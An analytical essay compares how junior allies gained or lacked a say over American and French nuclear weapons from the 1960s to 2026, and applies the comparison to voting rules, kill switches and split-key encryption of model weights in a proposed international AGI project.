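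By 1983 many politicians wanted the government to reconsider a dual key for cruise missiles. One told the Commons in February that there was "a strong case on merit for a dual key on cruise missiles" (Hansard, 1983). Critics pointed out that Britain had a dual key for the Thor missiles, the only other land-based missiles the Americans had stationed there. About 35 Conservatives signed a motion demanding a dual key before its sponsor, Alan Clark, withdrew it.

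On 8 March, Thatcher and four senior ministers discussed whether to ask for a second key, and the UK Cabinet minutes record several objections. The missiles were in Europe to make it more believable that the United States would fight for its allies, and a second key would weaken their deterrent effect. Asking for one would also suggest that Britain now wanted to restrain the Americans, when the missiles were originally meant to make sure they were ready to act. If Washington concluded that Britain had lost confidence in it, it might become less cooperative over Trident, the submarine missile Britain was buying for its own deterrent.

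The other host countries made the request riskier still. Italy was already pressing for some form of dual control, and ministers expected it to press for a dual key if Britain did. West Germany could not do the same because, according to the minutes, "internal political imperatives" kept it from acquiring even an indirect share in control over weapons that could hit Soviet territory. Its acceptance of the missiles depended on the hosts having similar terms, and it might no longer regard the terms as similar if Britain and Italy had keys and it did not. A British veto could therefore have wrecked the whole deployment.

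Ministers also doubted that a key would add much. They thought a president who expected Britain to refuse would be unlikely to break the existing promise of a joint decision, because he could use other weapons under sole American control.

But they did not simply trust Washington. Heseltine proposed adding some 200 British guards to the 220 already planned, which could bring the British share of the force to as much as two-thirds. The group discussed sending the prime minister's consent to the base through a separate British channel, so that an order to fire would not be valid until her consent arrived. That would have given Britain something close to a dual key, though it would not have been called one. Thatcher also wanted the president to declare publicly that he would not contemplate releasing the weapons without her taking part in the decision. She thought the Americans might have to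 be told that she could not resist demands for a dual key without such a statement.

Britain did not get everything it asked for. It wanted the missiles to stay on their bases until the prime minister agreed to disperse them, except in an emergency. The Americans objected that dispersal was a way to protect the missiles and that military commanders should be able to order it. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, the agreement of May 1983 left dispersal to NATO procedures.

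The British case shows that an ally could want the ability to stop a launch and still not want a formal veto. The minutes are better evidence than a public statement would be, because the ministers were speaking in secret and had no need to flatter the Americans. But they were not choosing freely, because they expected a dual key to lose them goodwill over Trident and perhaps the alliance's missile programme. This suggests that they accepted the existing terms more than that they preferred to have no veto.

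Bonn's position had changed more. In the 1960s it had wanted a share in the Multilateral Force, whose Polaris missiles could have reached the Soviet Union. By 1983, if the British were right, political obstacles prevented it from sharing in comparable missiles. The British do not specify those obstacles, and a German document would be stronger evidence. But Schmidt's remark about the MLF also suggests that Bonn had come to see sharing in such weapons as a liability.

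The demand for a veto in 1983 came mostly from parliaments and the public, who were more afraid of an American launch than their governments were. Governments still mainly feared that Washington would not act, and a dual-key veto would not have eased that fear.

### What Germany's own missiles were worth

West Germany did have a dual key to its own 72 Pershing IA missiles, an older, shorter-range type it had acquired in the 1960s. They could fly about 720 kilometres, so their targets lay in the two German states or nearby.

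These missiles became important in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreeing on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which would eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Bonn was not a party to the talks, and on 4 June Kohl told parliament that the German missiles had never been part of them. In early August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, asked why West Germany was putting a historic disarmament treaty at risk.

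Unlike a seat in the NPG, West Germany's launchers had given it a chance to obstruct an agreement between the superpowers. But on 26 August, Kohl announced that West Germany would dismantle them if the superpowers ratified a treaty abolishing all such missiles worldwide, agreed on satisfactory verification and kept to their timetable.

Gassert argues in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace* that Kohl was mainly giving way to pressure at home, though this looked like surrender to foreign pressure. His coalition partners, the Free Democrats, had opposed modernising the missiles since May and could have formed part of a parliamentary majority for disarmament. Most West Germans agreed with them. Erich Honecker, the East German leader, was due to make his first visit to Bonn in September, and the government knew that Moscow would not allow it if Kohl held out.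 In Gassert's account, the Reagan administration had even pressed Bonn that summer to modernise the missiles, as NATO had decided in 1983.

Some in Kohl's camp disagreed with him. Franz Josef Strauß, the Bavarian premier, called the decision "totally irresponsible". Conservatives feared that without such weapons a war might again be confined to German soil, sparing the superpowers' territory. The defence minister, Manfred Wörner, had hoped to use the missiles as a bargaining chip in later talks on shorter-range weapons.

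Ownership therefore gave Bonn a real choice, but not a very attractive one. The missiles were ageing, would soon need replacing, and could not serve their nuclear purpose without American warheads. Kohl could delay a treaty that most of his voters wanted, or give up the missiles and take credit for helping to make it possible. The dual key itself hardly affected the outcome. Kohl gave up the missiles and pointed to the sacrifice in his talks with Honecker.

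### The missile that Bonn did not want replaced

The INF Treaty left NATO's integrated forces with only short-range land-based nuclear missiles, mainly Lance. Its range was only 110 kilometres, so many of its likely targets were in East or West Germany. The United States had first deployed it in 1972, and keeping it in service beyond 1995 would have been very expensive. Washington planned a replacement with a range of about 450 kilometres, just below the treaty's lower limit.

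Bonn's interest was now the opposite of what it had been in 1979. The missiles planned in 1979 would have carried a war beyond Germany, while the new one would at best carry it a little further east. Kohl faced strong public opposition and a federal election in 1990, and he hoped to delay a decision on deployment until 1991. But the US Congress might refuse to pay for the missile unless NATO promised to deploy it. Carter had faced much the same problem with the neutron bomb.

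Binnendijk, writing in early 1989, shows how the alliance tried to conceal the dispute. To spare West German feelings, NATO avoided the word "modernization" in its communiqués and said that nuclear forces would be "kept up to date where necessary". It also called for reductions in short-range missiles "in conjunction with" progress on conventional and chemical weapons. Most West Germans took the phrase to mean simultaneous negotiations, while the Americans said that talks on the missiles would have to wait.

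Washington had applied pressure of its own in February 1988, when Frank Carlucci, the defense secretary, suggested that a decision not to modernise could lead Congress to start withdrawing troops from Europe. West Germany still depended on those troops, so the threat was serious. Even so, at a summit in Brussels in May 1989 NATO's leaders postponed the decision on deployment until 1992 and agreed to negotiate on short-range missiles once cuts in conventional forces were under way. President George H. W. Bush cancelled the replacement in May 1990.

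At the Brussels summit the Americans wanted a firmer commitment, but they accepted a delay because they could not deploy the missile without West Germany. The summit took place six months before the Berlin Wall fell, so the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe does not explain the delay. By 1990, after that collapse, Washington would probably have dropped the missile whatever Bonn said.

The NPG had already discussed weapons of this kind. At Montebello in Canada in October 1983, it agreed to remove 1,400 American warheads from Europe and modernise the rest. The alliance had completed the removal by 1988, but most of the modernisation was late. The two parts of the decision were formally equal, but modernisation often required a host government to defend a new weapon to its voters, while removing warheads did not.

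This was a reversal from 1969, when Rogers warned Nixon that even suggesting a cut in the stockpile would cause serious political difficulties with the Europeans, although NATO had more weapons than it could use.

### The forum and the power to refuse

Allies were more successful when Washington needed something from them:

| Dispute | What Washington needed from allies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, 1969 | Agreement on a text | Europeans made signalling the main purpose of first use |
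| Agreement with Moscow, 1973 | Nothing from most of them | Most had no influence |
| Neutron bomb, 1977–78 | A public promise to host it | Carter deferred production |
| Long-range missiles, 1979 | Sites in several countries | Washington deployed weapons it had been slow to favour |
| Pershing IA, 1987 | German willingness to modernise | Bonn gave the missiles up |
| Lance replacement, 1989 | German willingness to host it | NATO postponed the decision |

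When allies wanted to stop an American plan, the host country's power to refuse the weapons mattered more than discussion in the NPG. The Americans dropped their plans for the neutron bomb and delayed the Lance replacement at least partly because the country that mattered most would not commit itself to taking the weapons, not because they had lost an argument in the NPG. A government rarely had to refuse outright, since asking for more time could have the same effect.

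The allies could not have obtained the 1979 decision through a veto or a refusal to host missiles, because neither could make the United States send them. The Germans and British needed to convince Washington that the gap was real, and the High Level Group gave their officials a regular opportunity to do so. Their willingness to provide sites helped, because the argument would have achieved little if no European country had been prepared to take the missiles.

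The two kinds of influence were therefore connected. Lutsch links West Germany's important position in NATO's nuclear consultation to its being one of the countries that a war in Central Europe would have affected most. West Germany also supplied launchers and aircraft for American warheads. Both gave Washington reason to listen to it in any committee.

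## Why the arrangement lasted

During the Cold War the junior allies had several reasons to accept consultation, and most of these applied at the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered. After 1989 the threat shrank and later returned, and European governments came to doubt American protection, while the NPG and the NPT stayed in place. The usual explanations for the arrangement's survival predict different things about this period:

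| Explanation | What it predicts after 1989 |
|---|---|
| A common threat | Hosts give up the weapons as the threat falls |
| Dependence on American protection | Allies look for another protector when they doubt Washington |
| A physical share in the weapons | Hosts pay to keep their part, and allies without one are less content |
| Vagueness about who decides in war | Allies balk at a protector who says openly that it will decide alone |
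| Treaty limits on alternatives | Allies ask only for what the NPT allows |
| Habit and expertise from the NPG | Experienced members defend the arrangement, and newcomers find it harder to accept |

### Hosts without an enemy

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. A month later the NPG agreed to cut NATO's stockpile in Europe by about 80 per cent. The artillery shells and Lance missiles left, and several allies lost the dual-key arrangements that covered them. Only aircraft bombs remained. The United States removed them from Greece in 2001 and from Britain by about 2008, and unofficial estimates now put the number in Europe at around 100.

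The threat explains how many weapons NATO kept much better than it explains why NATO kept any. If the threat alone had sustained the arrangement, the other hosts should have given up their American bombs, as Greece did. *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe* (Höller, 2026) still lists Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy and Turkey as hosts.

It is plausible that the hosts were insuring themselves against a hostile Russia, since a few bombs cost little to keep. But if low danger counts as a reason for insurance and high danger as a reason for protection, no level of threat could disprove this explanation.

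The German government came close to giving up the nuclear weapons based in Germany. In October 2009 a new coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats promised to press NATO and Washington to withdraw those that remained. Guido Westerwelle, the Free Democratic foreign minister, had campaigned for this. In February 2010 he and his counterparts from Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Norway asked for a debate on NATO's nuclear policy. In March a large cross-party majority in the German parliament backed withdrawal.

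The other allies disagreed. Several Central European members saw the bombs as proof that the United States would defend them. In April, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton told NATO's foreign ministers that sharing nuclear risks and responsibilities widely was fundamental to the alliance. In November, NATO's leaders, including Chancellor Angela Merkel, declared that NATO would remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons existed. They ordered a review of the alliance's forces, which ended in 2012 with no bombs removed.

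Germany, like any host, could have insisted that the United States remove its nuclear weapons, and their removal from Greece had caused no crisis in the alliance. But Berlin had promised from the beginning to act together with its allies, and Merkel was less keen on withdrawal than her foreign minister. The arrangement therefore survived in Germany partly because countries such as Poland and the Baltic states, which hosted no bombs themselves but had never stopped feeling threatened, wanted Germany to keep them.

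The German government now wanted the weapons on its territory removed, whereas in the 1960s the West German government had wanted more control over them. Consultation could not satisfy everyone on this, but it let the government drop the request gradually.

### What hosts paid to stay hosts

The German Tornado, the aircraft assigned to carry the bombs, was due to retire around 2030. A government that wanted to end its nuclear role could have done so by not replacing it. In May 2020 Rolf Mützenich, who led the Social Democrats in parliament, called for the bombs to leave. But the coalition agreement of November 2021, which his party signed, promised a successor to the Tornado and referred to the nuclear role. On 14 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the government announced that it would buy 35 American F-35 fighters for that role. Parliament's budget committee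 approved the purchase that December, at a cost of about 10 billion euros.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine clearly made Germany's F-35 purchase easier to defend, but Germany had promised to replace the Tornado before the invasion. Belgium had chosen the F-35 in 2018, and the Netherlands and Italy had also ordered it. These three countries wanted modern fighters anyway, so only part of the cost can be attributed to their nuclear role. Germany is better evidence of what an ally would spend on a nuclear role because it bought the F-35 mainly for that purpose.

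Besides the dual key, German governments have cited the voice that came with the nuclear role as a return on its cost. In their 2018 coalition agreement, the Christian and Social Democrats wrote that Germany had an interest in taking part in strategic discussions and planning as long as NATO's strategy included nuclear weapons. Formally, Germany did not need to host bombs to take part, because every NATO member except France belongs to the Nuclear Planning Group. The argument makes sense only if hosts believe that the other members listen to them more.

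Britain made a similar choice even though it has nuclear weapons of its own. In June 2025 it announced that it would buy 12 F-35s and join the allies whose aircraft can deliver American nuclear bombs. Like Belgium, it will have no right to use those bombs without American approval.

Allies without a physical share did not leave or demand a veto. Norway and Denmark never had such a share, and Greece stayed content after it gave up its own. Poland is the exception, as its president, Andrzej Duda, publicly asked the Americans in March 2025 to station nuclear weapons there. Poland was still not on Höller's list of hosts in July 2026. A physical share seems to matter most to allies that already have one or feel directly exposed to Russia, and Poland's wish for one is hard to separate from its fear of attack.

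### A second protector with stricter terms

In *The Case for Nuclear Consultation with NATO*, a historical essay on the NPG, Lutsch (2016) wrote that America's allies felt its nuclear protection was their "least worst option". Until recently, nobody could test whether they would prefer another protector, because France, the only other candidate on the continent, had never offered enough to be a practical alternative.

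The question became practical after Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. In February Friedrich Merz, soon to be German chancellor, said Germany should ask Britain and France whether it could share in their nuclear protection. In March the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament he was talking seriously with France about it. In July Britain and France agreed that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, although each would still decide alone.

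President Emmanuel Macron gave the French answer a year after Tusk's speech, on 2 March 2026, at a submarine base in Brittany. He called the new policy "forward deterrence" (Macron, 2026, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*). Partners could take part in French nuclear exercises and support French operations with their conventional forces. France might temporarily send parts of its strategic air force to their territory, and would set up a political body with each partner to discuss threats, intelligence and how a war might escalate.

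He was just as definite that France would not share the final decision on a strike, its planning or its execution. Nor would France share the definition of the "vital interests" that its nuclear weapons exist to protect. It would give no guarantee in the strict sense, because a rigid one would lower the threshold for nuclear war and make France more predictable to its enemies.

France's partners also have no veto over the use of its nuclear weapons. Macron ruled out German aircraft carrying them, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Macron unveils expansion of France’s nuclear arsenal*, although some in Berlin had speculated about it. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) distinguishes the scheme from NATO's nuclear sharing because the weapons, the chain of command and the decision to use them all remain French. A partner can only refuse to let French aircraft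 into its territory.

Governments accepted these terms readily. Britain and seven other countries had joined the talks by the day of the speech, and Norway and Finland later brought the number to ten. In AFP's *Europe reacts to Macron's atomic offer* (2026), the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, described the purpose as "being at the table" and having better access to information and strategic decisions. Denmark was thus less wary of having a say than it had been in the 1950s, but Frederiksen still ruled out French nuclear weapons on Danish soil.

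Germany went furthest. Bundesregierung's *Joint declaration of President Macron and Chancellor Merz* (2026) set up a steering group to discuss doctrine and the right mix of conventional forces, missile defence and French nuclear weapons. In July, nuclear-capable French Rafale jets visited the German air base at Nörvenich, a visit that Bundesregierung's *Conclusion of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council* (2026) describes as the first operational step. The two countries also planned for German conventional forces to join a French nuclear exercise that year. Macron said Germany would not pay for the French deterrent, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Germany and France initiate nuclear cooperation as Europe seeks greater security independence* (2026). He expected the cooperation to consist of explanations, joint exercises and growing trust among the people involved.

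Both Franco-German texts describe the cooperation as adding to NATO's nuclear arrangements, not replacing them, and in March the two leaders named American weapons in Europe among the foundations of European security. *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the Center for Security Studies, a Swiss research institute, says the French scheme's success depends on NATO's arrangements continuing.

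Three of the five hosts of American bombs have joined France's nuclear deterrence effort. Italy declined, according to *France's Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, and Turkey is not among the ten countries involved. An unnamed European minister joked in the same report that the French would let allies take part in their deterrence "as much as the Americans". The dependence explanation fits the decisions to join fairly well, because allies that doubted Washington looked for additional protection. But it also predicts that they would move away from Washington if they could, and the French offer cannot test that because it gives them less control than they have over American bombs. Keeping the American arrangement therefore does not prove that they prefer it.

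Vipin Narang, who had overseen nuclear policy in the Pentagon, thought the French scheme was probably better than nothing but no substitute for American protection. For a partner that gives up nothing and pays nothing towards the French arsenal, a probable benefit is reason enough to join. We therefore cannot infer from its acceptance of French control what it would accept from France if the Americans left.

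### Whether vagueness was necessary

NATO never fully settled what would happen if an ally objected to a nuclear strike. The arrangement may have lasted because this ambiguity let each government believe, or at least tell its voters, what suited it. An American president could promise Congress that he alone would decide, while a German chancellor could point to consultation and the dual key.

Macron left no doubt about who decides in the French scheme, and ten countries joined anyway. An arrangement can therefore begin even when this point is clear, although the French scheme has not yet been tested over time.

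France has kept a different kind of vagueness by never defining its vital interests. But Macron asked whether anyone could imagine the survival of France's closest partners being at stake without affecting those interests. A partner can take this as a promise, while France remains free to decide otherwise. The French defence ministry's brochure *La dissuasion nucléaire française* says that the president may take the allies' interests into account but that the decision remains sovereign. This is close to the "special weight" that NATO gave certain allies' views in 1968.

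Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen*, thinks that France's refusal to share the definition of its vital interests could become a sticking point. She hopes detailed talks about possible scenarios will ease this, and notes that allies had not criticised the lack of a rigid guarantee. Florian Galleri, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sees a more basic contradiction. In AP's *Inside Macron’s new deterrence strategy* (2026), he argues that tying the French force to a collective European defence requires joint planning, and that France could not carry out a strike without consulting a partner. Macron would presumably answer that he can consult a partner without needing its permission, which has been the American position since the 1960s.

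Macron had to be clear about national control partly because of French voters. According to The Wall Street Journal, full national control makes the policy acceptable across French politics, including to Marine Le Pen's far-right party, which was leading the polls for the spring 2027 presidential election. Vagueness helped NATO governments that had to defend the arrangement to sceptical publics in host countries, but French sceptics feared giving too much away, so clarity answered them better.

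The same election is a reason the partners may want firmer terms later. Bruno Tertrais, a French nuclear expert, warned that under a president from Le Pen's party the deterrent would lose credibility with both Russia and the allies. The partners could ask France's next president to renew Macron's promises, as Britain did with each new American president, but Macron's promises are much vaguer than the American ones.

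### What the treaty still leaves open

The NPT ended Bonn's hopes of a share in a fleet, and it has become stricter since. In 1990 the two German states confirmed their renunciation of nuclear weapons in the treaty that settled the terms of unification. In 1995 the NPT's members made it permanent, so Germany could no longer leave through the time limit its diplomats had wanted in 1967.

The treaty does explain why today's offers exclude a power to initiate. Macron and Merz promised in March 2026 to keep to their obligations under it.

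The Non-Proliferation Treaty has not ruled out a veto in practice, since NATO's dual keys have survived under it. France could have promised not to launch from a partner's territory without that partner's consent, as the Americans promised Italy in 1962. It made no such promise because of its own policy, not because of the treaty.

Under Bonn's old interpretation, the treaty also leaves open the "European option". Lübkemeier (2025), in *Mapping the Realm of the Unknown*, explains that nobody has used it because the European Union consists of nation states, which is an obstacle to a collective nuclear deterrent. A common force would need someone authorized to fire it on behalf of all of them.

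Not everyone in Europe accepts the limits. The Polish president, Karol Nawrocki, has expressed support for a national deterrent but has not proposed a particular scheme. Tusk's government, which conducts the talks with France, has kept to what the treaty permits.

### Officials who had thought it through

According to a record that Lutsch quotes, Denis Healey told his NPG colleagues in 1969 that future historians would wonder why front-line countries left vital decisions to those furthest from the battle. He thought the front-line countries would go on doing so if they had been able to think the problem through in peacetime and agree in principle on what an emergency might require.

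Lutsch believes Healey was right. He credits the 1969 guidelines on first use with much of the front-line allies' confidence in American protection. In his view, consultation also helped NATO agree on the few bombs it kept after the Cold War. The dispute of 2009 to 2012 fits this account, because the Germans raised it in NATO, took part in the review and accepted the result. But their dependence on the Americans and their reluctance to quarrel with Poland would also explain this conduct.

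Newcomers are a better test of whether habit kept allies in the arrangement, since they had no habit of consultation when they joined. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, after decades outside military alliances. Both entered the NPG on the existing terms, and neither made a veto a condition. In 2026 both also joined the French talks, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, cited access to information as one of the reasons. An ally can evidently accept consultation without having practised it first. Both countries had joined NATO because they feared Russia, so the threat explains their acceptance better than habit does.

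Practice may still affect how well consultation works. France talks to its ten partners separately, so their defence officials keep ringing each other to compare what the French have told them, according to the Wall Street Journal report. In the NPG, even allies with secret bilateral terms could at least discuss nuclear policy around one table. RUSI's *Europe Started Talking Nuclear Deterrence. Still Missing*, a September 2026 commentary by Aylin Matlé, finds that the European debate lacks an understanding of joint responses and near-term steps. Healey had thought that front-line countries would need such an understanding before they could leave the decision to someone else.

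### South Korea's group without a key

South Korea also relies on American nuclear protection, but none of its forces deliver American weapons. The United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from the country in 1991. As North Korea built its arsenal, South Korean politicians began to ask for more than assurances. In January 2023, President Yoon Suk Yeol said publicly that his country might one day acquire its own nuclear weapons.

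In April 2023 Yoon and President Joe Biden adopted the Washington Declaration. Biden promised to make every effort to consult Seoul about any use of nuclear weapons on the Korean Peninsula, and Yoon reaffirmed his country's duties under the NPT. They also created the Nuclear Consultative Group (NCG), which began work that July. The declaration promised South Korea wider access to information about American nuclear planning for a war with the North, according to 24 Chasa's *САЩ и Южна Корея обсъдиха мерки за засилване на ядреното възпиране*, a Bulgarian version of a Reuters report. Since then the two militaries have planned how South Korean conventional forces would support an American nuclear operation.

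| | Hosts of American bombs in NATO | France's partners | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where they discuss nuclear policy | In the NPG, with all members except France | In separate groups with France | In the NCG, with the United States |
| What their forces contribute | Aircraft that can deliver American bombs, except perhaps in Turkey | Conventional support | Conventional support |
| Power to stop a strike | Over their own aircraft | None, beyond refusing to host French aircraft | None |
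| Power to initiate | No | No | No |

The group has met regularly as governments changed in both countries. Its seventh meeting was due in Washington on 7 and 8 December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on NK nuclear deterrence* (2026).

But South Korea cannot always rely on it to express a common position. In December 2025 the two governments' joint statement left out North Korea and its denuclearisation for the first time. Observers suspected that Washington did not want to spoil a possible meeting between Trump and North Korean leader Kim Jong-un. Infobae's *Seúl y Washington reincorporan la desnuclearización del régimen norcoreano a un informe* (2026) reports that the goal of denuclearisation returned in the June 2026 statement. President Lee Jae-myung had called for keeping the goal that week, but the White House had also said that Trump and Chinese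 leader Xi Jinping had reaffirmed it in May. Seoul may have persuaded the Americans, or American policy may have changed for other reasons.

Many South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons, which consultation cannot give them. In December 2021 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American research institute, surveyed 1,500 adults, and 71 per cent supported a South Korean nuclear weapon. In the spring of 2025 the Asan Institute, in Seoul, polled about 1,000 people and found about 76 per cent in favour. The group has therefore not reduced public support for a national bomb. These percentages probably overstate how many people would accept the consequences, since support usually falls when polls mention sanctions or damage to the alliance.

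The government has been more cautious than the public. Lee warned in June 2026 that giving up on denuclearisation could lead other countries in the region, such as Japan, to build nuclear weapons. But his government also wants standing American approval to enrich uranium to low levels and reprocess spent fuel. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches interagency team for U.S. talks on civil uranium enrichment* (2026), the present agreement requires American consent for both, and Seoul wants to secure fuel for its power stations. Both technologies would also shorten the path to a bomb. Seoul may want only the fuel, but it would also be keeping open the option of a bomb while giving up little, as Bonn did in the 1960s.

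Support for a national bomb is high in South Korea, which has no dual-key arrangement, while no German or Dutch government has come close to proposing a bomb of its own. At first sight, this suggests that consultation satisfies allies less when they have no physical share in the weapons.

When the Chicago Council asked South Koreans to choose between a national weapon and American weapons stationed in their country, 67 per cent chose a national weapon and 9 per cent chose the American ones. The question did not describe a dual key, and a share in delivering the weapons might have been more popular than merely hosting them. Still, American bombs on South Korean aircraft seem unlikely to satisfy most people who want a national arsenal.

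The comparison has other weaknesses. The South Korean evidence comes mainly from opinion polls, while the NATO evidence comes mainly from governments, which have to consider sanctions and treaties. German voters often wanted the bombs removed while their government kept them. South Korea also has a nuclear-armed enemy on its border and no other allies in the NCG to support it in a dispute with Washington. The NCG is three years old, and the NPG had not satisfied Bonn after three years either. Even a dual key would not let South Korea initiate nuclear use on its own, as a national bomb would.

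## What say minor partners would have in proposed joint AGI projects

No joint AGI project appears to exist as of late 2026, so only proposals can be compared with NATO's arrangements. In October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative on "Super Intelligence", according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). It aims to speed up scientific discovery, widen researchers' access to computing and try new ways of funding science, not to build AGI jointly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) treats a global development project as something governments would still have to create.

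Most designs are too general to show who could outvote whom. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is an exception. Its author, William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation, also posted it on a forum as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill 2026). He calls it closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications and is sure that many of the specifics are wrong. Its gaps may therefore not all be deliberate, but some of them determine how much say minor partners would have.

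### Nine founders and their shares

MacAskill's project would have nine founding states. Five of them already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes": the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is too, but he leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Other countries, including China, and large companies could buy shares later. Members would finance the project, share its profits and stop training the most advanced AI models outside it.

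Votes would depend on equity, meaning each member's share in the ownership of the project:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other members, including companies | 23% |

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it did not attack members or train very large models without permission. MacAskill does not make clear whether the 10 per cent for such countries would carry votes. Companies could own shares but not vote.

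The eight other founders would average less than 2 per cent each. A country would need more than 1 per cent of the investment for a seat on the board of governors. If the eight split their share in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would probably not get a seat.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a project in which the United States would make the day-to-day decisions and the other partners would have real influence over a small number of important ones. This is because MacAskill expects that the United States would not join on worse terms and that the project would be too slow if all the partners made every decision together.

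### What the United States could decide alone

Most decisions would need a simple majority. With 52 per cent of the vote, the United States could pass or block any of them, even if all other members voted the other way. On these decisions the minor partners would have consultation at most, because their representatives could argue their case on the board but not change the outcome without US support.

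Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States could block any of them, because the other shareholders could never have more than 48 per cent. To pass one, it would need another 14.7 percentage points if every share carried a vote. The nine founders together would have 67 per cent, only a third of a point more than required, so the United States would need the support of practically every other founder if all the remaining shareholders opposed a decision. But if other countries bought the whole 23 per cent for sale and sided with the United States, together they would have 75 per cent without any of the other founders.

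The result changes if some shares do not count. MacAskill does not specify whether the total would include shares owned by companies, and the answer decides whether the United States needs anyone else's votes:

| Shares that count towards the total | American share of the votes | Enough for a major decision? |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52.0% | No |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | No |
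| All except the 23% for sale, if companies own it | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only those of the nine founders | 77.6% | Yes |

With 52 per cent of the equity, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself if 22 per cent of the equity did not count, since 52 is two-thirds of 78. If the countries in good standing had no votes, the uncounted share would reach 22 per cent once companies bought another 12 per cent, about half of what is for sale.

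The project would also sell the 23 per cent in stages, to pay for successive rounds of training. If unsold shares did not count, the United States would start with 67.5 per cent of the votes, even if the countries in good standing could vote. It would keep a two-thirds majority until other countries had bought more than 1 per cent of the equity. Until then, it would not need any other voter's support to choose, for example, the company that would develop AGI.

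MacAskill probably did not intend this. His summary gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes as well as the equity. A treaty could fix the voting share in a single sentence, and a minor partner would want to see that wording before signing.

### The rule that four founders could use

In MacAskill's summary, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine. This rule counts countries, not shares, so New Zealand's vote would have the same weight as the United States'. One ally alone could not block a major decision, but any four founders could. The four chip-supplying countries could do so together, as could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

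The draft treaty in the appendix omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If companies owned the 23 per cent and their shares did not count, the United States could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. The minor partners might therefore have only consultation under the draft, instead of the collective veto they would have under the summary.

Even the founders' rule would protect them only on the decisions that count as major. The draft lists:

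- which company develops AGI
- limits on the values and loyalties that developers may train into it, for example to keep it from being loyal to one country or person
- when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned
- whether to give companies the intellectual property
- which willing countries to exclude, and which non-members are in good standing
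- amendments to the treaty and enforcement of the project's agreements

The list does not include starting or stopping a training run. The project would follow a responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safety measures a developer must have in place before it builds more capable models. Members would adopt this policy by two-thirds of the votes, and it could require a pause. If it did not require one, Washington could continue to train a model that its partners thought too dangerous, and they could only refuse to deploy it.

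The effect of that refusal would depend on what "deployment" means, which MacAskill does not define. If deployment means only release to customers, the project could use a new model for its own AI research before the partners voted on it.

The list gives the minor partners little help if the United States breaks the rules, because enforcement would need two-thirds of the votes and Washington could veto enforcement against itself. The list also omits permission to train models outside the project, which members would need for any model that takes more than 10^27 calculations to train. An American majority could presumably grant this permission to an American company and refuse it to a Korean one.

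### Switches and split weights

MacAskill recognises that votes would be useless if the United States seized the project's data centres after creating AGI. He therefore proposes two physical checks, though the draft treaty contains neither.

The first is a kill switch. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. He does not specify whether one leader could act alone. If so, each founder would have its own veto over the running of the project. This would be much stronger than NATO's dual key, which let an ally block the use of only its own launchers and aircraft. If all nine had to agree, the switches could not be used against the United States without its consent. If the number required were somewhere in between, the minor partners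 would have another collective veto.

MacAskill doubts that Washington would accept such switches. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of his note, suggests a milder scheme, closer to the dual key, in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. If the minor partners owned all the chips outside the United States, they could destroy half of the project's computing power, which would slow the Americans down but not stop them.

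Shutting down computers also does not help if someone has copied the model and can run it elsewhere. The other check is meant to prevent this. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The newsletter version mentions Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard method for such an arrangement. It would be simplest to apply it to the key that decrypts the weights, as follows:

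1. The project turns the key into a number, *k*.
2. It chooses five other numbers at random and uses them to write a formula, *f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵*. The calculations use a special arithmetic with a limited set of numbers.
3. It gives the first founder the value of *f(1)*, the second the value of *f(2)*, and so on up to *f(9)*.
4. Any six founders can combine their values to work out the formula, and *f(0)* gives them the key. Five values are compatible with every possible key, so five founders learn nothing.

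Four founders could keep the model locked by withholding their values, because the other five would have too few to unlock it. This would give the four the same veto as they had under the founders' rule, but it would not depend on the United States respecting a vote.

But the method treats all founders alike, so six of the eight minor partners could also recover the key without the United States. If they also had the encrypted weights, they could try to run the model in the data centres outside America. The voting rules would forbid this, because Washington can block any deployment, but the partners would still have something close to a physical power to initiate, which no junior NATO ally ever obtained. American negotiators would probably insist on a version in which nobody could unlock the model without the United States.

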